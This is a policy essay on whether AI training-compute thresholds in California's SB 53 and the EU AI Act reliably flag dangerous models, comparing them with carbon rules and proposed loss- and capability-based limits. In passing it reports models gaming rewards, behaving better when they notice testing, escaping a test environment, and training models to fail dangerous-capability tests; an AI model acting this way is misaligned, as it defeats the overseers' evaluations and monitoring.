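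A developer can get under the threshold without giving up much compute only if its training run would barely exceed it. Cutting a run from 1.01 × 10²⁶ to 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP exempts the developer from the law and removes only 2% of the compute, which would hardly affect the model. Cutting a run from 3 × 10²⁶ to just below the threshold would remove two-thirds. A cluster of models at 9.8 or 9.9 × 10²⁵ would therefore be suspicious, while a model at 3 × 10²⁵ is much more likely to have been trained efficiently, unless the developer had moved a lot of compute into the uncounted stages.

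SB 53 already blocks some of the easiest ways to avoid its thresholds. A developer can't stay under the compute threshold by splitting one large run into a small run and a long period of fine-tuning, because both count toward the total. Nor can it escape the heavier duties by placing its AI work in a subsidiary with little revenue, because the law includes affiliates' revenue.

The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because such evidence would be hard to find. Sallee and Slemrod used published fuel ratings for 1,221 car models to detect bunching. Leading AI developers release far fewer models and often keep the compute secret, and outside estimates are too rough to distinguish 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP from 1.01 × 10²⁶. European regulators are better placed to look, because the AI Act requires most developers of general-purpose models, including many below 10²⁵ FLOP, to record how much compute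 they used and give the figure to the Commission on request.

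## Is a crude compute threshold a useful trigger or a false assurance?

A compute threshold is a useful trigger if most dangerous models are above it, or if people keep checking models below it. The first condition seemed more likely to hold in 2023 and 2024, when policymakers first chose today's figures, than it does now. Nobody has measured whether the second holds. Carbon rules offer some guidance, but a single gap in an AI rule could do far more damage than one in a carbon rule.

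### Why start with compute?

Governments can use compute as a proxy to decide which AI models should be tested for dangerous capabilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that testing every model would force developers to run expensive tests on thousands of models that plainly pose no such danger, and that many startups would not survive the cost. The essay proposes that developers test every model above a compute threshold, and that the government then restrict only those found to have dangerous capabilities.

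*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes a detailed case for using compute in the first stage, although it calls compute a "very crude proxy for risk". Three loose links connect compute to risk. More compute usually lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. A model with lower loss can usually do more. And a model that can do more is usually riskier, because people can misuse it in more ways and will rely on it more heavily. If each link had a correlation of 0.8, and compute affected risk in no other way, the correlation between compute and risk would be only 0.8³, or about 0.5.

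Heim and Koessler prefer compute anyway because regulators can use it early and cheaply. Large training runs cost so much that developers work out in advance how much compute they will need, so a rule can require them to protect a model from theft before training begins. Outsiders can also check how much compute a developer used. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law article from the Institute for Law and AI, points out that cloud companies already bill customers for the hours they use each chip. A regulator could compare those bills with the compute a developer reports without learning how the model works. That check is harder when a developer owns its data centres.

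Capability tests measure something closer to risk than compute, but they are a poor way to decide who must take the tests. The law article explains that results can change with small differences in the wording of a question, and that testers choose different tests for the same ability. Proving that a model can't do something is also much harder than proving that it can. If the law depended on a known test, a developer could train its model to do badly on it.

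Heim and Koessler say compute is harder to game because a developer that uses the same methods with less compute gets a weaker model. This would make *β* high in the earlier model of gaming.

On this view, a threshold used as a filter can be crude because crossing it leads only to closer examination. Similarly, when the EPA assesses ecological risks, it first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and carries out a thorough study only if it does. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom requested, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools".

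Second-stage testers can clear a harmless model above the threshold, but they may never see a dangerous one below it.

### How closely does compute track what a model can do?

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) concludes that the thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Neither the US order nor the EU's AI Act explained why its figure was the right one, and the relationship between compute and performance keeps changing. On one public leaderboard, the best score among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Developers had improved their data and fine-tuning and given models tools such as search, which add little or nothing to training compute.

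Hooker also gives examples of small models that beat much larger ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, with 176 billion. These examples are weaker evidence than they look, because parameter count doesn't measure training compute. A small model trained on a lot of text can use as many operations as a large one trained on little. Some of the examples also compare models of different ages, so they show progress over time rather than the effect of compute at a given time.

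*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) offers better evidence. It covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and separates the effect of compute on a broad knowledge and reasoning test from the effects of release date and developer. Ten times as much compute multiplied a model's odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%.

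Both sides can use their results. At the frontier, compute explained 80% to 90% of the differences in performance, which supports Heim and Koessler's view that a regulator looking for the most capable models should start with the largest. But across all 809 models, compute explained only 32%. The compute that major developers needed to reach one fixed, fairly low score fell about 50-fold in just over two years. Within companies, even after allowing for release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. If that spread held at the frontier, a model trained with 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below even the EU's threshold, could get the same score as one the same company trained with 10²⁶.

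A high score on a general test doesn't make a model dangerous, so this study can't show how many dangerous models are below a threshold. Its compute figures are also calculated from parameters and training text, so they leave out reinforcement learning, which was just becoming important when the study's data ended.

More recent figures support Hooker. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss after pre-training, but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that the techniques behind reasoning models let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. A tenfold reduction would take a model from 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, twice California's threshold, to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the threshold.

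Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually. They recommended counting only pre-training, because the later stages usually added only about 1% more compute. That was reasonable in mid-2024, but a tenfold saving from one family of techniques doesn't seem gradual. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong.

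Transformer anticipated this problem and suggested counting reinforcement learning too, as California and the EU do. That helps, but it would not have caught the Claude models below California's threshold in 2026. Anthropic's figures for them already include training after pre-training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post.

Developers can also improve a model's answers after training, for example by having it attempt a question many times and choosing the best attempt. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that would normally take 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ if the developer uses enough computation on each answer, though these figures are illustrative rather than measured. No training threshold counts this computation, however carefully its drafters define training. Ansari still considers thresholds a useful first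 screen.

### Would a threshold cover too few developers or too many?

In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, Dean Ball makes an economic case against thresholds. US banking law regulates banks more strictly once they reach a certain size, but banks still want to grow. AI developers, by contrast, pay for compute and would like to use less of it even without a law. A compute threshold gives them another reason to use less.

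Ball then argues that regulators have no good way to update a threshold. If they raise it as the largest models grow, the rule covers only the richest companies, which already test their models. Smaller developers soon reach the same capabilities with less compute, so the rule doesn't cover them. If the threshold stays at 10²⁶ while computing gets cheaper, it will eventually cover much of the industry.

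The first half of this argument leaves out the value of early warning. If large developers find that their newest models can help attackers, governments have some time to prepare before smaller developers can build models that do the same. Ball is right that the largest companies tested their models before any law required it, but they could have stopped whenever testing delayed a release.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 81 will exceed 10²⁶. Those numbers might strain a small regulator, but they are far from the whole industry. Hooker worries about the opposite problem, a threshold so high that it becomes "decorative". A threshold will cover more models each year if developers use better methods to build stronger models with the same budget or more, and fewer if they use them to save money. Anthropic's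 2026 models suggest that some developers are getting frontier performance without large increases in compute.

Whether a threshold spares small developers also depends on where it is set. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the computing for a final training run would cost about $70 million at 10²⁶ FLOP and about $7 million at 10²⁵. They noted that the computing power a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years, so a 10²⁵ run may now cost nearer $3.5 million, which a well-funded startup could afford. In November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, complained that a proposed US threshold of 10²⁵ would affect small developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). California avoids much of the problem by reserving its heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

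### Could a threshold make the models below it look safe?

A threshold could leave the public worse off than no rule if it made people less careful with systems below it. van der Geest (2025), in *Bigger Might Not Be Better*, fears that this will happen with systems that already affect people's lives. The Dutch tax agency looked for benefits fraud with a simple algorithm that needed very little computing power and relied partly on income and on whether people had a second nationality. It wrongly flagged many families, and the agency's demands for money led to family separations and suicides.

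Heim and Koessler would agree that a compute threshold is the wrong tool for such cases. They argue that most AI rules should not depend on compute, and the EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI in areas such as hiring, education and public services. Those separate rules answer the legal objection but do not fully answer van der Geest's worry about priorities, because the same officials may have to enforce both sets of rules. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) similarly warns that companies' safety teams could neglect existing harms to meet requirements about hypothetical ones. Hooker led Cohere's research arm, so the two documents are not independent, and Cohere develops AI models itself, so it has an interest in which models the rules cover.

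Catastrophic risks can come from small systems too. The law article describes how researchers reversed the goal of MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, so that it searched for poisons. In less than six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates. Some were known biochemical agents, and others were new compounds that looked at least as deadly.

The 2023 US order tried to cover such tools with a lower threshold of 10²³ for biological models, but Hooker also found problems with that threshold. One model had exceeded it sixfold without seeming more dangerous than earlier ones. A developer could also avoid it by keeping biological sequences below half of a model's training data.

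None of these examples proves that a threshold reduces attention to smaller models. The Dutch scandal and the MegaSyn experiment both happened before any compute threshold existed. The closest evidence comes from carbon, where emissions per megawatt-hour rose at exempt US power plants whose owners also had plants in the reporting programme. AI companies might likewise move safety staff to the models that the law covers. They might also treat the threshold as an excuse to neglect smaller models, much as some buyers of carbon credits may have used the credits as an excuse to emit.

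However, false assurance can only reduce attention that a model was already getting. A small developer that never tested for dangerous capabilities has no testing to cut. The danger is therefore greatest for models that developers or outside researchers would otherwise have checked carefully.

### A simple calculation

Suppose developers release *N* dangerous models over some period, and a share *s* are above the threshold. Without a law, voluntary testing and outside researchers would catch a fraction *v* of all the dangerous models before they do harm. Under the law, required review catches a fraction *r* of those above the threshold, but attention to the rest falls, so people catch only a fraction *v′* of those below it.

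Above the threshold, the law adds *Ns*(*r* − *v*) catches. Below it, the law loses *N*(1 − *s*)(*v* − *v′*). The net gain is therefore:

Gain = *N*[*s*(*r* − *v*) − (1 − *s*)(*v* − *v′*)]

Let *N* be 4, *r* be 0.8 and *v* be 0.4. Without the law, people would catch 1.6 of the four dangerous models on average.

| Share above the threshold (*s*) | Fraction caught below it (*v′*) | Models caught with the law | Gain |
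|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.4 (no change) | 2.8 | +1.2 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 2.4 | +0.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 (no change) | 2.0 | +0.4 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |

The table's inputs are invented, so it shows what a law's benefit depends on, but not whether any real law helps. If attention below the threshold stays the same, even a badly placed threshold does some good, provided that required review catches more than voluntary testing would. If that attention disappears, the gain becomes *N*(*sr* − *v*), so the law helps only when *s* is greater than *v*/*r*. With these numbers, more than half of the dangerous models would have to be above the threshold.

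Partial declines in attention matter more, because attention is unlikely to disappear altogether. If only a quarter of the dangerous models are above the threshold, the fraction caught below it can fall from 0.4 to about 0.27 before the law does more harm than good. If three-quarters are above, the law does more good than harm even if that fraction falls to zero.

The critics dispute different parts of the formula. Hooker's evidence suggests that *s* is low or falling. Ball points out that large companies already test their models, which means that *r* − *v* is small. Cohere and van der Geest worry about *v′*.

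Ball's point also means that false assurance does more harm, because the better voluntary testing is, the less a law can add and the more it can displace. Suppose voluntary testing would already catch 70% of the dangerous models, and three-quarters of the dangerous models are above the threshold. If attention to models below the threshold didn't change, the law would catch only 0.3 more models. If that attention disappeared, the law would catch 0.4 fewer.

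A law could also increase attention to models below the threshold. Smaller companies might learn how to test their models from large developers' published safety frameworks, or customers might come to expect such testing because of them. If *s* were 0.25 and the fraction caught below the threshold rose from 0.4 to 0.5, the gain would be 0.7 models instead of 0.4.

The formula leaves out the cost of reviewing harmless models and treats every dangerous model as equally harmful. It also assumes that catching a dangerous model prevents the harm, although a developer might find a problem and release the model anyway.

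### Which of these numbers could anyone measure?

Regulators could estimate *s* by running the same capability tests on models above and below the threshold, then comparing the results with developers' compute records. The European Commission is well placed to do this because it can request compute figures for models below its threshold. The estimate would depend on which capabilities count as dangerous and how often the tests miss them. It would also differ between laws, because more of the same models exceed a lower threshold.

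The success rate of required review, *r*, may be the easiest to study. Researchers could give reviewers models with flaws known only to the researchers and count how many the reviewers find. In the Gujarat experiment, independent staff similarly checked auditors' work by repeating their measurements.

The attention figures are harder to estimate. Records from before the laws could show how thoroughly developers tested models of different sizes, which would give a rough idea of *v*. Researchers could then check whether testing of models just below a threshold declined once the law took effect, as measured by hours spent, the number of outside testers or the safety reports published. But testing methods are changing quickly for other reasons, and developers usually sell the same model in many countries, so researchers would struggle to find a comparison group like the one outside the EU ETS.

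The number of dangerous models, *N*, is also unknown, but it doesn't affect whether the law helps or harms, only by how much.

### How far does the carbon record carry over?

A tonne of CO2 does the same harm to the climate wherever it comes from, so regulators can calculate how much of the problem a threshold covers. The sites in the US reporting programme, for example, produce roughly half of the country's emissions. Nobody can produce such a figure for AI, because the risk from each FLOP varies. Hooker points out that two models trained with the same compute count the same even if only one has had safety training. This difference from carbon counts heavily against compute thresholds, because regulators cannot be sure that the models below a threshold are harmless, whereas they can exempt thousands of small boilers knowing that each does little harm.

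Efficiency also has opposite effects in the two fields. A factory that makes the same steel with fewer emissions has done what the carbon rule intended, whereas a developer that trains an equally capable model with less compute may become exempt even though the risk is unchanged. A compute rule can therefore fail even if no developer tries to evade it. Evidence on gamed carbon metrics is of little help with this problem, which is closer to what happened to the US limits on supercomputer exports.

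Partial success is worth more in a carbon scheme than in an AI compute threshold. If the EU ETS cuts its plants' emissions by 10%, that CO2 stays out of the atmosphere even if some plants cheat. Regulators can also lower the cap later to make up for a weak start. But a single AI model that the compute threshold misses might cause a disaster that no later rule could undo.

Catching some of the dangerous models could still make a disaster much less likely. Suppose each uncaught model has an independent 5% chance of causing one. Four uncaught models would then have about an 18.5% chance of causing at least one disaster, and catching two of them would reduce that to just under 10%. If each had a 90% chance, catching two would reduce the overall risk only from 99.99% to 99%. Partial screening therefore helps a lot when each missed model is unlikely to cause a disaster, but very little when each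 probably would. It also helps less against deliberate misuse, because an attacker who can't use one model may switch to another that nobody has checked.

Rules that do more than trigger scrutiny need a more reliable threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026), which considers ways for governments to restrain advanced AI, says training thresholds work only if the models that developers can train below them "remain non-dangerous". A reporting rule can still provide useful warnings when it misses some models.

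Unlike AI researchers, carbon researchers can also check results by comparing reported emissions with fuel records and regulated plants with unregulated ones. Compute has the advantage that chip records can confirm the reported number, but no dataset shows how much risk an AI law has removed. A year without an AI catastrophe could mean that the law worked, or that no model was dangerous enough to cause one. Incident reports would help, but a rise in reports could mean either more accidents or more honest reporting. An AI threshold could therefore have stopped working years before anyone could prove it.

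The clearest advantage of compute thresholds over carbon metrics is that few companies develop frontier models, so a government could afford to send expert inspectors to every one. The EU ETS has to rely on reports and hired auditors partly because it covers around 10,000 sites. Examining a model is much harder than reading a fuel meter, but inspectors could look at a company's internal tests and interview the people who ran them. They could also ask about models below the compute threshold. California's law already covers Anthropic, for example, so an inspector there could also have asked about the Claude models that fell below it.

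## How could a crude compute threshold be corrected?

Lawmakers could move the threshold, add other grounds for scrutinizing a model, or measure something other than compute. Moving the threshold is simplest, but more efficient training could undo the change in little more than a year. Adding other grounds would catch more of the models below the threshold, provided that somebody looks for them. OpenAI and Anthropic are still arguing over alternatives to compute, and developers could game all of them to some degree.

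### Moving the line

The EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the 10²⁵ threshold when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make it out of date. The Commission writes the amendment, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months, or six if they extend the period. California's procedure is slower. Its Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year, starting by January 2027, on whether to update the definition of a frontier model, but only a new law can change the 10²⁶ figure.

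Anthropic has argued since June 2026 that the rules for large developers should start at 10²⁵ FLOP, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released this year used less than 10²⁶. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any training run above 10²⁶, even if it did nothing to slow its research. California's 10²⁶ threshold would then miss all of that developer's models.

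A lower threshold would also help with distillation. The student model in the earlier example used 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of its own, so a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover it without anyone having to count its teacher's compute.

Lowering the threshold might help only for a while. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in models trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. California's current threshold would not cover them, but a threshold of 10²⁵ would. The 50-fold fall in compute described earlier works out at roughly sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could produce the same ability a year later with about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the new threshold too. Efficiency may improve more slowly for harder abilities, but lowering the threshold once is unlikely to be enough.

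David Sacks, the former Trump adviser, objects that a lower threshold would cover the wrong companies. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he warned in October that a bill written by Anthropic and circulating in Congress would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. In November he added that 10²⁵ FLOP was far below the frontier. EconoTimes put leading models at around 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times higher.

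Four days later Anthropic disclosed its compute figures, which make the 10²⁷ estimate look too high for many frontier models, though it could still be right for the largest.

Sacks's argument about the burden on small companies is stronger. But Anthropic's proposal applies to large developers, and a revenue test like California's would exempt start-ups from the heavier duties until they grew.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Anthropic already publishes safety reports and has to follow a safety framework in California, so a lower threshold would burden it relatively little and might burden its rivals more. But a lower threshold would also cover many of Anthropic's own models, which suggests that burdening others is not its only aim. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and start-up investors gain when start-ups have fewer rules to follow.

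Developers would still have an incentive to keep training compute just under a lower threshold. If they knew when the change would take effect, they could also rush to release models before then, unless the rule covered existing models.

### Adding other routes into scrutiny

Caputo (2025) observed in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that most frontier AI laws assume developers make better models by scaling up pre-training. A law can depend less on that assumption if it also subjects models to scrutiny for reasons other than training compute.

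The European Commission can designate models below 10²⁵ FLOP on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The AI Act lists what it should consider, including the model's training data, test results and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once the developer has made it available to 10,000 registered business users there. The Commission could therefore designate an efficient model such as DeepSeek-V3.

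Designation works only if officials notice the model, and they will often notice it after its release, when thousands of people may already have downloaded it. A developer would also have a reason to withhold worrying test results or to lobby the officials who decide. Fixed thresholds are crude, but they leave less room for lobbying over individual models.

Incident reports can alert a regulator to dangerous models regardless of their compute, if the law doesn't limit reporting to models above a threshold. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) says OpenAI wants SB 53 to make developers monitor for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This duty would probably cover the break-in at Hugging Face, but it would not cover a model that escaped its test environment without attacking anyone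 else. It would also still apply only to frontier models, so a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations could do the same thing without anyone having to report it.

Removing the compute condition would close that gap but create another problem. If developers have to report only the incidents they find, a careless developer that finds none will look safest. The rule would therefore also have to require monitoring and include some check on whether the monitoring works. Regulators would also receive more reports than they could investigate. Ziosi lists how to sort incident reports among the design choices that will shape California's oversight for years.

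Another approach is to regulate the developer instead of the model. A measure proposed in California would create a commission to oversee "frontier AI companies", defined partly by their scale and whether they do substantial AI research in the state, according to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026). If such a rule covered everything a company trained, a developer could not avoid scrutiny by training a model more efficiently or by moving risky work to an exempt model, as US power companies may have moved emissions to their exempt plants.

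This approach would miss a small company with a dangerous model. It would also give companies new numbers to game. A company might license its technology to a legally separate firm with little revenue, or describe research spending as something else. If the rule depended on research done in California, the company could move its researchers to Nevada.

When a law uses two thresholds, whether it joins them with "and" or "or" matters as much as the numbers. SB 53's heavier duties apply only to developers above both the compute threshold and the revenue threshold. Suppose half of all dangerous models are above a compute threshold, half come from companies above a revenue threshold, and the two are unrelated. A law that applies only above both thresholds would cover a quarter of the dangerous models, while a law that applies above either would cover three-quarters. A developer could escape the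 first law by getting under one threshold, but would have to get under both to escape the second. However, the second law would also cover many more harmless models.

California's November 2026 report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, would go further. It recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and that independent testers check models throughout training, development and use, according to the Governor of California's announcement. Its proposals would also let the state limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. Officials could order a company that refused to contain a dangerous system to shut it down (Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

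Baseline standards would apply some duties to every model, which would reduce the risk that developers neglect models below the threshold. But small companies would have to meet the standards too, which would strengthen Sacks's objection. Lawmakers could limit the cost by keeping the standards simple and requiring expensive tests only for models that other evidence suggests are dangerous.

Independent testing could help reviewers catch more of the dangerous models that the rules cover, but it would not by itself extend the rules to more models. Its value depends on whom the testers answer to, as the value of auditing did in Gujarat. If AI developers can choose and pay their own testers, they may look for lenient ones. California has begun to deal with this through two laws that Newsom recently signed. One creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and the other sets up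 a register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence.

Newsom commissioned the report in September, in an order that revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). California went from the Hugging Face incident to detailed proposals in four months. The EU took eight years from its first binding limit on cars' CO2 to replace the emissions test, and about a decade to start withdrawing the surplus allowances that built up after 2008. But the California proposals are not yet law, and AI models change much faster than cars or power stations.

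### Would pre-training loss be a better measure?

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers use pre-training loss as a common measure of progress. Developers can calculate this measure of prediction error before reinforcement learning begins. If *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, then over *n* tokens:

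Loss = −(1/*n*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *pₙ*)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69. If that probability rises to 60%, the loss falls to 0.51. Researchers also use perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. In this example, perplexity falls from 2 to about 1.67.

Pachocki suggested limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. The passage, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), includes a prediction that major new abilities will appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's released GPT-6.2 Astra had a loss of 0.761 on the company's own code, and a stronger internal model had reached 0.732 by November.

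Training an equally good predictor with less compute lowers the compute figure but leaves the loss unchanged, so greater efficiency alone would not exempt a model from a threshold based on loss.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most important is that it leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale (Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*). GPT-4o and o3 are not an isolated case, as the figures in 凤凰网 show:

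| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different text and in different units, so the OpenAI figures can't be compared with the Claude ones. Among OpenAI's models, a rule against a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Kaplan concludes that loss gives a "lower bound" on what a model can do but no upper bound. A low loss therefore shows that a model is capable, but a model with a high loss may be capable too.

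OpenAI's longer record supports the same conclusion. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came almost three years apart. A regulator watching only loss would have seen hardly any progress. Since then, OpenAI's pre-training has improved quickly again, so loss may now be more informative.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress isn't reflected in loss. He predicted the capability scores of 19 downloadable reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from their loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year. So about 52% of the progress would have continued even if loss had stopped falling (95% confidence interval 35% to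 75%). The sample is small, and the leading companies' private models may behave differently. Developers would also put more effort into everything else if they could no longer improve pre-training.

Loss is easy to game as well. A developer facing a loss limit would want its loss to look high, unlike a carmaker, which wanted its official CO2 figure to look low. The developer could do this without making the finished product much worse, by changing the last stage of pre-training or by training the model partly on a different task. Customers don't choose models by their loss, so a bad figure would do the developer almost no harm. In the earlier model of gaming, *β* would be close to zero.

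*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z, but if it gives zero probability to a token containing that letter and the token appears in the test, its loss is infinite. An auditor would spot that trick at once. To catch subtler ones, experts would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to see whether hidden abilities appeared.

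Even honest companies can get different figures because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 30. If one company splits the passage into 20 tokens and the other into 30, their losses per token are 1.5 and 1.0. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a careless comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to a limit. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts easily corrects this. Davidmanheim also thinks loss is harder to game than most alternatives, though a developer set on sabotaging its own score could still do so easily.

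Kaplan's remaining objection is that limiting pre-training could make AI more dangerous. Developers would use more reinforcement learning on smaller pre-trained models, and a badly designed reward can train a model to maximise its score instead of doing what people want. In Anthropic's automated tests for bad behaviour, where lower scores are better, its smallest recent model scored 3.19 and its largest 2.67, with two others in between.

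That evidence is thin, since it covers only four models from one company. Kaplan also cautioned, according to 凤凰网, that the largest model was the most likely to notice it was being tested. That may partly explain why it behaved better. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that models with stronger pre-training can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors will improve too.

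The worry about riskier training applies mainly to limits. If a low loss only triggered an inspection, a developer would have much less reason to redesign its training to avoid the inspection. But a trigger based on loss alone would still have missed o3.

Larsen and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would nonetheless welcome a loss limit if a reasonable third party enforced it. They expect people to notice blatant gaming and improve the rule. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods that the limit stopped them from using. Whoever later broke the limit, or stole the methods, could then advance very quickly. The surplus of allowances in the EU ETS posed a similar problem.

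### Do capability tests escape the problem?

Kaplan's proposal would fix part of the problem. He wants to keep loss as an early warning, but add a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Unlike loss, a broad capability score includes the gains from reinforcement learning. It is also hard to game, because a developer would have to make its product worse or lie about it. Anthropic's released models score slightly higher than OpenAI's on Anthropic's index, so a limit based on the index might restrict Anthropic first. That makes self-interest a less likely motive for the proposal, although Anthropic calculates the scores itself and tested its own models under more favourable settings.

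The argument about cost is weaker for specific dangerous abilities. Few customers pay for a model that can help make a biological weapon, so a developer would lose little by lowering its score on a test for that ability. It could reduce the ability itself by keeping dangerous material out of the training data, which is like abatement. Or it could game the test by training the model to fail the questions the developer expects, leaving the ability intact. Both methods might produce the same score.

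Better tests can make the second trick harder. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes trials in which novices attempt a simulated version of the main steps in a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. The difference in their success rates shows how much the model helped. Such trials measure something much closer to the danger than compute or loss does, but they take time and money, which is why regulators wanted a cheap first filter.

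Tests are also becoming too easy for leading models. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) describes leading models reaching the top of a widely used set of tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. By November, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. If two models both score 99%, the test can't show whether one is far more capable. This may not matter for a trigger, because regulators can examine both models, but it matters a great deal if a law sets a maximum level of ability or treats a test result as proof that a model is safe.

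Outside evaluators could help with both gaming and outdated tests. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to letting some evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's, including to unreleased models. These evaluators could write new test questions that the developer had not seen. They would still depend on the companies for access, unless a law guaranteed it.

Capability tests can't replace compute before training, because the model doesn't exist yet. A law could require a developer to report planned compute before training, the model's loss after pre-training and its test results after reinforcement learning. A model with unremarkable planned compute could still come under scrutiny because of its loss or test results.
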